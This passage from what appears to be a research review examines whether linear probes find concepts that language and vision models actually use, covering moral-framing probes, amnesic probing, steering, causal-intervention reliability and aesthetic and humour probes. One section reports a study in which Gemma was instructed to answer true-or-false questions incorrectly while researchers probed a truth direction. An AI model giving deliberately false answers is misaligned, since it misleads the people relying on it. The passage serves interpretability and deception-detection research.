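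Patching at layer 20 shows that much of the information that decides the verdict has reached the last token by that layer. It does not isolate framing, because the copied activations carry all the information from the story that has reached that token. *Decoded but Unused* reports no random control for this test. A useful control would copy activations from a different dilemma with the same framing. If activations from a sympathetic story about Hodor also softened the verdict on an unrelated killing, they would have to contain something more general than the details of his death.

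The team next found the four directions that captured most of the variation in the differences between sympathetic and condemning activations, and deleted the activations' components along all four. They repeated the test after taking the answer direction out of the space these four directions span, because the first deletion might have worked only by erasing an answer the model had already formed. The table shows how much of the 12.18-logit shift disappeared.

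| Removed from the activations | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer direction alone | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Four framing directions | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| The same, without the answer direction | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| The most effective of 20 random four-dimensional spaces | 23% | 5% | 29% |

At layer 20, removing the answer direction had little effect, but removing the framing directions eliminated most of the shift. The information that would change the verdict was already present at that layer, mostly in a form that did not yet favour either answer. The random spaces were matched for size, so general damage explains at most a small part of the effect. But the four framing directions are the main ways in which the two sets of activations differ, so removing them makes the two runs more alike whether the difference is in sympathy, narrator or facts. The comparison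 with random spaces therefore doesn't show that these directions represent *framing*.

In the last test, the team chose ten attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These were the heads whose output differed most between framings in the direction of "Yes". Replacing each head's output with its average over the dataset reduced the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04 logits. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers, drawn ten times, changed the shift by +0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95. The effect is clearly real, but its size is less surprising because the team picked the heads for contributing to the same difference on the same 100 dilemmas.

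### Could the base model answer the question?

The team ran no causal tests on the base model, so the claim that it doesn't use framing rests on its near-zero shift and low cosine, both of which depend on the words "Yes" and "No". A base model may continue a story and a question with more story or another question instead of an answer. In that case, its preference between the two words is weak evidence of how it judges the act.

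The confidence intervals give some reason to suspect this. With 100 dilemmas, their widths imply that individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits in the base model and 14 in the tuned one. So the base model's preference hardly moved in either direction, although the two versions of a dilemma often have different narrators and mention different facts. This is what we would expect if the model wasn't answering the question. If it had understood the question but ignored the framing, it should still have reacted to some of those other differences.

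Konrad and colleagues report no check that the base model can answer yes-or-no questions. To see if the verdict score separates clear cases, they could ask the model whether Paris is in France and whether robbing a beggar for fun is justified. A few solved examples in the prompt would show it the format without retraining. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to "What he did was cruel" and "What he did was brave" as the next sentence would suit a text predictor even better.

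If the base model passed these checks and still showed no shift, the paper's conclusion would be much stronger. If it failed them, tuning may just have taught the model to answer questions. That would have connected framing to "Yes" and "No" along with everything else relevant to an answer, and the experiment would provide little evidence about moral judgment in particular.

### Framing, tone or different facts

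Probe accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer of both models. The earliest layers have combined little of the context, so this suggests that individual words reveal much of the framing. The paper reports no lexical floor for comparison. *Shingeki no Features*, an account of an earlier stage of the project, gives a peak accuracy of 0.80 on forty dilemmas after controlling for writing style. The gap between this and the later 0.92 and 0.97 also suggests that wording contributes to probe accuracy, but it isn't a clean estimate of the effect of style because the data differed too.

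The strongest control for tone is a set of ten dilemmas in which the team kept register, length and emotional vocabulary the same across framings. The tuned model's verdict still shifted by 10.78 logits on average, and towards "Yes" in all ten, so emotional words are unlikely to account for the whole shift. But the team gives no probe accuracy for this set, so the results don't show what the probe detects. The existing probe could easily be tested on these texts. If it could no longer tell the framings apart, the probe and the model would be responding to different things.

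Another control used thirty pairs of pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the direction between the pleasant and unpleasant descriptions had a cosine of 0.02 with the answer direction, compared with 0.31 for moral framing. The team concludes that the model isn't just passing on a general good or bad tone. But it makes little sense to ask whether "these actions" are justified after a description of soup, so a model could ignore tone there and still be influenced by it in a story about a killing.

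Recognition of the characters doesn't explain the results either. When the team replaced the names in forty dilemmas with neutral labels, the probe was still 99.2% accurate. The verdict shift was 6.19 logits, compared with 8.96 with the original names.

The paired versions in the published examples also contain different facts. In the most extreme example, a character unleashes a weapon that kills most of humanity. He narrates the sympathetic version, explaining that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people and that he found no other way. A refugee boy narrates the condemning version, describing the deaths of his family and millions of others. Each version leaves out the main facts of the other. In the Hodor example, even the act changes, from his sacrifice to the family's decision to leave him. A careful human judge might well give different verdicts on the two versions, so part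 of the 12.18 logits may be a response to new information.

In 17 dilemmas, the tuned model judged the act more harshly after the sympathetic version. In 15 of these, the wrongdoer narrates the sympathetic version. Without those 15, the average shift rises to 15.22 logits. A perfect framing probe would label the wrongdoers' accounts sympathetic, so anyone who used its score to predict the model's verdicts in those 15 dilemmas would expect more lenient judgments when the model's were harsher.

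### Removing what a probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a general test of whether a model uses the property a probe detects. They removed one probe direction after another, as in the method Kumar's group later criticised, until no linear probe could detect the property, then measured how much worse the model performed. They applied the test to BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any removal.

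| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
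| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries, but removing that information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused. The random control matters most for grammatical relations, where removing the property took 738 directions and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. Most of the damage therefore came from the number of directions removed.

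As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct label for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. Performance recovered for most properties but not fully for grammatical relations, so removing them had also destroyed other information.

In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So a property that doesn't help with one task may help slightly with another, and the same could be true of moral framing in a base model. The framing might make no difference to whether the model answers "Yes" or "No" and still help it predict how the story continues.

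### Readable parts and active parts

A probe's direction can also mix components that affect the model's output with others that affect only the probe's score. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the truth direction that Bürger's group had developed. This second network rewrites activations as a sum of a few "features" from 16,384 learned directions. The researchers asked the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to label statements true or false and instructed it to answer incorrectly.

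The team ranked the features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. The team then removed features from the activations and counted how many answers changed.

| Removed from the activations | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
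| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing features that were only on the probe's list moved the probe's score about five times as far as removing the shared features, but changed fewer answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the interventions hadn't simply broken it. They hadn't made it honest either. In one run, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

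The title overstates the problem, since the probe's direction clearly did affect the answers. Selecting features by alignment alone failed to identify the important parts of that direction, because alignment ignores how strongly each feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared features did.

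*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked a direction that probes can read across eight training stages in each of six sizes of the open model Pythia. From the earliest stage, step 1,000, probes predicted the correct answer in four families of simple tasks with an AUROC of at least 0.990. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions of the same magnitude. In four of the other five, all early in training, it pushed the answer the wrong way.

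At step 1,000, the largest model's own answers had an AUROC of only 0.524. It could hardly do the tasks, so the probe was perhaps detecting a surface cue in the prompts. The steering results are also less conclusive for large models. The biggest effect in the experiment was 0.016, while Xun's measure of background noise was 0.029 and 0.033 for the two largest models, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. Xun concludes that a probe may detect a concept well and still be useless for steering the model. That fits the directions tested, but steering along other directions in the same models might have worked.

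*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to remove directions that predict a concept without affecting the output. Doing so improved steering by a median of 29%, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The paper also found that the directions that promote a concept vary considerably between contexts, so a null result on one set of prompts doesn't prove that a model never uses a direction.

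### Steering a moral stance

In *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, Liga and Yu (2025) steered a model's moral judgments and checked for side effects. They used 284 minimal pairs, such as "Lying to save face is morally …" and "Lying to save lives is morally …". For each pair, they took the difference between the two last-token activations at ten layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added it while the model processed one of the sentences. They measured how far the model's preference moved from words like "wrong" towards words like "acceptable".

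To decide what counts as a real change, the researchers steered the model on neutral prompts about topics such as the weather and set a threshold that 95% of the resulting changes stayed below. At the best steering strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) passed this threshold in the expected direction. The paper also describes 278 pairs as shifting in the permissive direction, but its results table appears to give 278 as the total number of permissive answers after steering, compared with 253 before. If so, the net gain was only 25 permissive answers.

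Changing just five neurons in each of two late layers seemed to work far better, succeeding on every pair, but Liga and Yu had also halved the threshold. They chose the sign of each change by trying a small push on the same prompt and reversing it if it went the wrong way. Under those rules, almost any neurons with some influence on the answer could look effective. Liga and Yu leave tests with random directions for later work.

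To check for side effects, they compared the text the model wrote after neutral prompts with and without steering. All 852 outputs were identical. However, the description of the method doesn't make clear whether steering was fully active during the check, because a mask could switch it off. The prompts also had little to do with morality. Steering that made every sentence sound kinder might not change how the model completes "The capital of France is", but might still alter its answers about whether an act was legal, polite or sad, which are the concepts a supposed moral direction is most likely to affect by mistake.

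### What an intervention can get wrong

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured side effects inside the network. They call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They tested subject-verb agreement in BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the property that should stay the same is the number of the noun nearer the verb ("keys"). They measured both properties before and after the intervention, using separate probes trained on data in which the two were independent.

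| Intervention at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the activations to the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Search for a small change that fools a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Repeatedly remove probe directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Remove an optimised set of directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is low whenever either of them is low. Methods that replaced one value with another scored higher than methods that removed the property, even when both used the same trained classifiers. This is partly because of how the test scores removal. After a perfect removal, the checking probe should give "singular" and "plural" equal probabilities, but every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on activations that lack this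 information.

Researchers could apply the same check to a moral direction. Before attributing a changed verdict to wrongness, they could use other probes to test whether the intervention also changed the representation of tone, harm or the narrator. Those probes would need balanced training data, or they would mix up the same features. A more basic control is to repeat the intervention with random directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that removing and adding its moral directions changed the model's output, but says that without such controls, the change could be a general effect of intervening on the model.

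An intervention can also create activations unlike any the model normally produces. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared steered and patched activations with ordinary ones. Their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99, and their length within about 10%. These numbers are only partly reassuring, because activations from unrelated prompts at the same position already had cosines of 0.997 or more. It is more convincing that the same interventions at the next token disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence.

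*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that unusual activations matter because they can switch on "hidden pathways", parts of the network that are inactive on natural text but influence the output once activated. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching along a single direction can do this. Suppose one number in an activation differs between prompts A and B but has no effect on the output, while a second number would affect the output but is 0 for both prompts. We then patch from A into B along the diagonal between these two coordinates, v = (1, 1)/√2.

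| | Differs, but has no effect | Has an effect, but doesn't differ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 |
| B after patching along v | 0 | 1 |

The projections of A and B on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Patching adds their difference, √2, times v to B, which raises both numbers by 1. The second number is now 1, and the output changes as if the model had been given A. Patching either number alone would not have changed the output, because the model never used the first number and the second carried no information about the prompts.

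If the first number encoded moral framing, this patch would make an unused representation seem to control the verdict. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside the small neural networks within each layer, and less of a problem in the main stream of activations that runs between layers. The full patches in *Decoded but Unused* replaced the whole activation in that stream with one the model had produced, so this illusion doesn't affect them. Removing a four-dimensional space is riskier because it leaves a combination of values that may never occur naturally.

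Searching for the direction with the largest effect increases the risk of a misleading result. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models and then used a method that optimises a direction for successful patching. On a task about gender, 81 to 100% of the method's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways. The experiment doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models, but it is a reason to prefer directions built from differences of means, which aren't tuned to change the output.

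The opposite error is also possible. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that become active when an intervention disables the usual ones, so a model may rely on a direction and still give the same answer without it.

### What a score tracks and what the model uses

Whether a probe measures a concept is a separate question from whether the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose the model's verdict depends on only one of the two vectors from the wallet example, *u* for wrongness and *v* for unpleasant tone, which are at right angles and equally long.

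| Probe direction | The verdict depends on | Does the score measure wrongness alone? | Does steering along the probe change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | wrongness | yes | yes |
| u | tone | yes | no |
| u + 0.8v | wrongness | no | yes |
| u + 0.8v | tone | no | yes |

The second row describes a valid measure that the model does not use, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature without being connected to the heating. The score changes with wrongness but not with tone. It meets even Lin's stricter condition that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score, because that condition concerns only how the score is produced.

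The last row is the case more likely to mislead, because steering succeeds even though the model responds only to tone. The failed steering on ETHICS and the successful reversal of a moral direction by Cho's team are therefore evidence about the models' answers, but neither can settle whether the score measured morality.

Whether the model has to use the information a probe reads depends on what the probe is for. A probe only has to track the concept if it is meant to show that activations carry information about wrongness, or to alert a human when a conversation turns to cruelty. Showing that the model *judges* an act to be wrong takes more than that, because a judgment normally makes some difference to what someone says or does. It would be strange to call a pattern in the activations a judgment if it affected no output at all.

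One output is too few to establish that the model does not use moral framing. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes the judgment a model gives after reasoning about what another person should do from the action it chooses for itself in the first word of its answer. A direction could affect one and not the other. The evidence for the base Gemma model covers only a single choice between "Yes" and "No", so the model might still use moral framing when it writes the next line of the story.

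## Probes for beauty and aesthetic quality in images

Researchers train aesthetic probes to predict people's ratings of pictures from the activations of networks that process images. These probes predict ratings well, but many attributes of a picture other than its beauty would also predict them well. Few experiments change one attribute while keeping the rest of the picture fixed.

### Probes for lighting, colour and composition

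Two recent studies use AADB, a set of about 10,000 photographs introduced in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation* (2016). People rated each photograph overall and on 11 attributes, including lighting, vivid colour and the rule of thirds, the guideline of placing the subject a third of the way across the frame.

In *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) probed five models that accept both images and text. They showed the models each photograph with the instruction "Assess the aesthetics of this image" and averaged the activations over the text tokens at each layer. They then used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to fit a linear map from these averages to the ratings. For comparison, they probed DINOv3, a network trained on images without text. The table shows rank correlations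 between predicted and actual ratings for held-out photographs.

| Rating | Best vision-language model | Best DINOv3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| Emphasis on the main object | 0.722 | 0.696 |
| Vivid colour | 0.696 | 0.686 |
| Interesting content | 0.633 | 0.579 |
| Lighting | 0.509 | 0.439 |
| Rule of thirds | 0.288 | 0.230 |
| Motion blur | 0.188 | 0.161 |

Each figure is the best over all layers, so it slightly overstates how well the probes do. The overall rating is easier to predict than any single attribute. The rule of thirds is among the hardest to predict, perhaps because the ratings are noisy or because averaging over tokens blurs information about position. For motion blur, more than half of the photographs have the same rating, which leaves little to predict.

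The probes work even when the model isn't asked to judge the picture. When Ryu and Yanaka replaced the instruction with a request to describe the weather, the overall correlation in the smallest model fell only from 0.725 to 0.718.

Because some attributes are correlated, a probe for one might be detecting another. To check this, Ryu and Yanaka repeated the probing on greyscale and warped copies of the photographs. Removing colour made predictions of vivid colour much worse but hardly affected those of object emphasis, while warping had the opposite effect, so a single cue can't explain both results. But the ratings still came from the original photographs, so the test shows which information survives each change, not whether a probe's score responds correctly to that change. A more direct test would keep the original probe and measure how far its vivid-colour score falls when the colour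 is removed.

On PARA, another set of photographs, the probes reached correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, but Ryu and Yanaka trust these results less. PARA's raters scored every attribute on one screen, and their ratings of colour, light and composition largely rise and fall together. Campbell and Fiske faced the same problem with schoolchildren whose classmates rated them as both honest and courteous.

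Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, built their directions from sets of example images. For each AADB attribute, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated photographs and computed their embeddings with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups and used its weight vector as a "concept activation vector". With *c* as this vector and *h* as the embedding of a new photograph, the concept score and the predicted beauty are

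s = (c · h) / |c|²

beauty = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₁s₁₁

The weights show how much each concept contributes. On AADB, interesting content had the largest weight and repetition had almost none. A second version adds a correction computed from the whole embedding. The table gives rank correlations with human scores on two sets of photographs and one of paintings.

| Method | AADB | PARA | BAID (paintings) |
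|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 0.697 | 0.803 | 0.380 |
| Concepts plus correction | 0.745 | 0.877 | 0.502 |
| Linear probe on the whole embedding | 0.740 | 0.872 | 0.435 |
| Charm, a specialised network | 0.754 | 0.905 | 0.368 |

Eleven concept scores therefore predict beauty almost as well as all 1,024 numbers in the embedding, but this doesn't show that each vector measures the concept it is named after. As with Shi's probes, there are far fewer training items than dimensions, so success on the training photographs is weak evidence. The two groups of photographs also aren't matched on other qualities, so those that best follow the rule of thirds may also be sharper or have a clearer subject. Liu and Wagemans report accuracy for the final beauty score but not for the individual concepts. A useful control would build 11 vectors from random groups of photographs. If those predicted beauty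 nearly as well, the named concepts would explain little of the accuracy.

For paintings, Liu and Wagemans used 26 styles and seven genres as concepts and learned a vector for each from LAPIS, a set of artworks with ratings. In predicting LAPIS ratings, flower painting got the highest weight and minimalism the lowest. The weights changed when they used the same vectors to predict scores in BAID, which come from votes in themed online contests and so measure popularity. There, Abstract Expressionism got the highest weight.

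### What information beauty ratings need

Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, asked how well beauty ratings can be predicted without language. They used 900 images, averaged the ratings that 100 to 110 people gave each one, and fitted linear probes to networks trained on images, text or both. They scored each probe by the share of explainable variance it predicted, which is its squared correlation with the ratings divided by the maximum that noise in the ratings allows.

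| Input to the probe | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Vision-only networks, average of 18 | 61% |
| Best vision-only network | 75% |
| CLIP networks | 81 to 87% |
| Machine-written captions, best combination | 60% |
| Word counts from one set of captions | 19% |

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so CLIP's advantage might come from the training images rather than the captions. The researchers also compared networks with the same design and the same 15 million training images. Adding caption matching to purely visual training raised the result by 6.7 percentage points, but replacing visual training with caption matching made no significant difference.

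Conwell and colleagues conclude that visual processing without words may be enough to support most of the experience of beauty. But a network trained only on images can distinguish a beach from a rubbish heap, so the comparison doesn't separate beauty of form from a pleasant subject. Captions predicted up to 60% of the explainable variance, even though they mostly name what is in a picture and rarely mention its lighting or composition, which suggests that subject matter is important. The 900 images were chosen to range from unpleasant to pleasant, which probably gives subject matter more influence than it would have among images of the same subject.

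Ryu and Yanaka's later comparison fits the finding that language adds a little. Models trained with text beat DINOv3 by 0.06 on the overall rating, although the models also differed in size and training data.

### Do models agree more about beautiful images?

In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) compared DINOv2, an earlier vision-only network, with four others by checking which images each network treats as similar. Two networks agree at 0.4 on a photograph if four of its ten nearest neighbours in one are also among its ten nearest in the other. Agreement was higher for photographs that people had rated as beautiful than for those rated ugly or middling.

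Rusnak's realist interpretation is that beauty has a basis in the structure of the world, and that different networks discover it because they model the same world. He acknowledges that people shape what the networks learn through the pictures they take and share.

The rival explanation is that beautiful photographs are more typical of the training data. Rusnak himself notes that people filter the photographs they put online by how good they look, so networks trained on web images may simply have had more practice with attractive ones. He made two checks:

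- He measured how far the beautiful and ugly sets were from ImageNet, a standard training set. The beautiful set was further away, which he takes as evidence against familiarity.
- He kept only one image for each kind of object that a classifier recognised, so that beautiful images couldn't gain from covering fewer subjects. He also added artworks, mostly Asian, that Chinese raters had scored. The difference in agreement remained.

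The second check is useful because Rusnak also found that networks agree more on any set with fewer kinds of object. The first is weak because most of the networks had trained on data other than ImageNet, and the distance he used compares whole sets, not single images. A thousand sunsets would be far from ImageNet's mixture of objects even if every network had trained on millions of sunsets.

Neither check controls for clarity. A blurred or cluttered photograph gives a network less information, so the photograph's nearest neighbours may be more arbitrary. Matching the two sets for sharpness would test this. Even if the realist reading is right, it doesn't validate any particular probe, because two networks could represent exactly the same photographs as similar without either having a direction for beauty.

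### Correlates, and one matched pair

The table lists four likely correlates of beauty ratings, with a way to separate each from the rest.

| Correlate | Reason to suspect it | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Captions predict much of the rating | Put a different object in the same place and light |
| Sharpness | In PARA, technical quality goes with every other rating | Blur the whole picture slightly |
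| Style | LAPIS raters preferred figurative to abstract art | Render the same scene in another style |
| Popularity | BAID's scores are contest votes | Collect new ratings from people who haven't seen the votes |

An image's popularity isn't a property of its pixels, so editing the image can't remove it. Whether subject matter is only a correlate of beauty depends on how beauty is defined, since many people would count a beautiful face as part of what makes a portrait beautiful.

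Composition is easier to isolate. Suppose a photograph 6,000 pixels wide shows a lighthouse in the middle, with plain sea and sky on both sides. Three square crops, each 3,000 pixels wide and differing only in horizontal position, give three compositions.

| Crop covers pixels | Position of the lighthouse |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 5,000 | one third of the way across |
| 1,500 to 4,500 | centre |
| 1,000 to 4,000 | two thirds of the way across |

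The lighthouse has the same size, light, colour and sharpness in all three crops. The centred crop shares 83% of its area with each of the others. A probe for the rule of thirds should score both off-centre crops above the centred one. The test requires both because something in the background, such as a boat near the right edge, could raise the score of the first crop but not the third. The crops are square because CLIP's usual preprocessing trims images to a square, which would change the lighthouse's relative position in a wider crop.

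A probe for beauty must also be compared with people's ratings of the crops, because geometry doesn't determine which crop is more beautiful. The probe's score should change in the same direction as the ratings and by a similar amount. If people clearly preferred the off-centre crops and the score stayed the same, the probe would be missing the effect of composition, however well it ranked unrelated photographs.

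Cropping is a safer way to change composition here than asking an image generator for a better one. In *PhotoFramer* (2025), open-source editing models failed to improve composition, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1 produced well-composed pictures but altered details of the original.

### Edited and matched images in existing studies

A search found no studies that apply this kind of test to an aesthetic probe or steer a model along such a probe's direction. The closest work edits images to train or test whole scoring systems, or to study people's preferences.

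Jia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Scores*, used edited pairs to train a scorer. Five image editors tried to improve each photograph, and three AI models judged the results. In a check on 500 pairs, the models' labels for the difference between an original and its edit had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human judgments, compared with 0.68 for their scores of single images. In the last stage of training, the scorer learned from groups of edits of one photograph. Mixing unrelated photographs into these groups lowered its average correlation with human ratings from 0.676 to 0.653. The team attributes this drop to the scorer learning preferences for certain subjects, which they say unrelated photographs encourage.

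They also give an example of such a preference, a badly processed photograph of a dog that people had rated 2.17. GPT-5 gave it 8.75 and an older specialist scorer gave it 8.05, but the new scorer gave it 3.17. One hand-picked picture can't show how common such errors are.

The training pairs are also confounded. In the first stage, Jia and colleagues kept a pair only if all three judges preferred the edited version, so any trace left by an image editor would identify the better picture. The scorer can't depend entirely on such traces, since it also did well on five sets of ordinary photographs. But a test of aesthetic sensitivity should also include edits that make pictures worse.

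In *AesCanvas*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark to test whether models can judge if an image suits a particular use. For instance, a mourning dress may be elegant but wrong for a festive evening. To test whether models notice the detail that decides the answer, they made a second version of each of 36 unsuitable images, changing only that detail so that the right answer went from "No" to "Yes".

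| Model | Changed from "No" to "Yes" | Changed from "Yes" to "No" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ArtiMuse (aesthetic specialist) | 6 | 0 |
| ArtQuant (aesthetic specialist) | 3 | 2 |

The specialist models switched to "Yes" least often, but a model cannot switch if it has already approved the unsuitable version. The specialists tend to approve too much. On the main benchmark, they answered "Yes" in about 60% of cases, when the correct share was 38%. The low counts for the general models could also mean that some edits did not make the image suitable. The test concerns suitability, so a model could fail it and still judge beauty well.

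*Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) uses series of similar photographs, which people had ranked, rather than edited images. Existing scorers that did well on unrelated photographs ranked these series poorly. One would expect this if their accuracy depended largely on subject matter, but small differences are also harder to judge.

Older studies edited images to find out what a property such as beauty looks like. *GANalyze* (2019) learned directions in an image generator that made pictures more or less memorable or beautiful, so that researchers could see what changed. A follow-up, *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022), measured changes in colourfulness, squareness and object size. These features may correlate with the score that guided the edits. In *Beauty Learning and Counterfactual Inference*, Li (2019) edited photographs of 50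 celebrities, for example by adding lipstick or a bigger nose, and asked people which versions they preferred. A beauty probe could be run on the same pairs to test whether it gives higher scores to the versions people preferred.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that 10 to 15% of the neurons and learned features they examined could be steered. Suppressing selected features made CLIP less easily misled by, for instance, text written on an object. Researchers could use similar methods to test whether a direction for beauty affects CLIP's preference between captions such as "a beautiful photo" and "an ugly photo".

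### Literary quality and humour

Searches for similar probes of text found even less, and no probes for literary quality as such. The closest work was *Activations as Features* (2025), which applies linear probes to essay scoring and describes whether writing quality is linearly encoded as an open question.

*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses a probe for text "quality", but its labels only record where a text came from. Humans wrote the positive examples, and the negative ones are back-translations (machine translations made as synthetic data). Translation often leaves stiff phrasing, so the probe may detect stiffness instead of quality. Testing it on clumsy human writing and carefully corrected translations would show which it detects.

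Humour has much better data. *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* (2019) introduced 15,095 news headlines that people had tried to make funny with a small edit, like the one in the title. Each has five ratings of funniness. Another set contains about 11,000 satirical headlines that players of an online game had rewritten as serious ones. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) used these pairs to compare how well language models and people remove humour.

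The main correlate of humour is surprise, since a joke usually puts an unlikely word where a likely one belongs. An edited headline therefore tends to differ from its original in both surprise and humour. Comparing funny edits with failed ones would be better, because the unfunny "President vows to cut gravel" is just as unexpected as the funny "President vows to cut hair". *Duluth at SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020) came close to a humour probe by predicting the ratings of edited headlines from the layers of a fixed language model. The search found no humour probe for a current model.

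### Average taste and personal taste

Even a perfect set of edits leaves open whose taste a probe should measure. The 900 images in Conwell's study have very stable average ratings, with a reliability of 0.988. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *n* raters is

R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

where *r* is the typical correlation between two individuals. With about 105 raters, a reliability of 0.988 implies an *r* of only about 0.44. A perfect predictor of the average would then have a correlation of about 0.66 with one person's ratings, the square root of 0.44. Some of the remainder is noise and some is real difference in taste.

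Ryu and Yanaka measured how much training a probe on a person's own ratings helps it predict that person's ratings of new images. For each of 200 people, they trained one probe on that person's ratings of 100 images and another on the average ratings of the same images. They tested both on the person's ratings of 50 new images. The results are for the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Photographs (PARA) | Artworks (LAPIS) |
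|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the person's ratings | 0.611 | 0.568 |
| Probe trained on average ratings | 0.603 | 0.420 |
| Asking the model for a score | 0.570 | 0.176 |

Training a probe on one person's ratings hardly mattered for photographs, where most people's ratings were close to the average, but it helped a great deal for art. One person liked colourful abstract works and disliked realistic portraits, while the probe for average taste favoured finely detailed drawings. When personal probes were trained on figurative works and tested on abstract ones, or the reverse, they did only slightly better than asking the model for a score, so they may have learned mainly which styles a person likes.

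The last row also shows that the activations contained much more information about people's preferences than the model's own scores did. Ryu and Yanaka warn that a model may not use everything a probe can read, as with moral framing in the base Gemma model.

Suppose an edit makes a painting more abstract, and half of the raters like it one point more while the other half like it one point less. The score from a probe for average taste should not change, while the score from a probe for one rater's taste should rise or fall by one point, depending on the rater's group. If a "beauty" score rises by one point, we learn what the score responds to, but not whether the response is an error. People who disagree about which acts are moral matters at all would likewise disagree about whether a wrongness probe's response is an error.

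This ambiguity affects widely used tools such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images from their CLIP embeddings. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the predictor and found that it favours realistic images and western and Japanese art, and that its design reflects the taste of LAION's founder. Making a realistic painting more abstract would probably lower its score. The lower score would be an error if the predictor is meant to measure what people in general find beautiful, but not if it is meant to measure the founder's taste.
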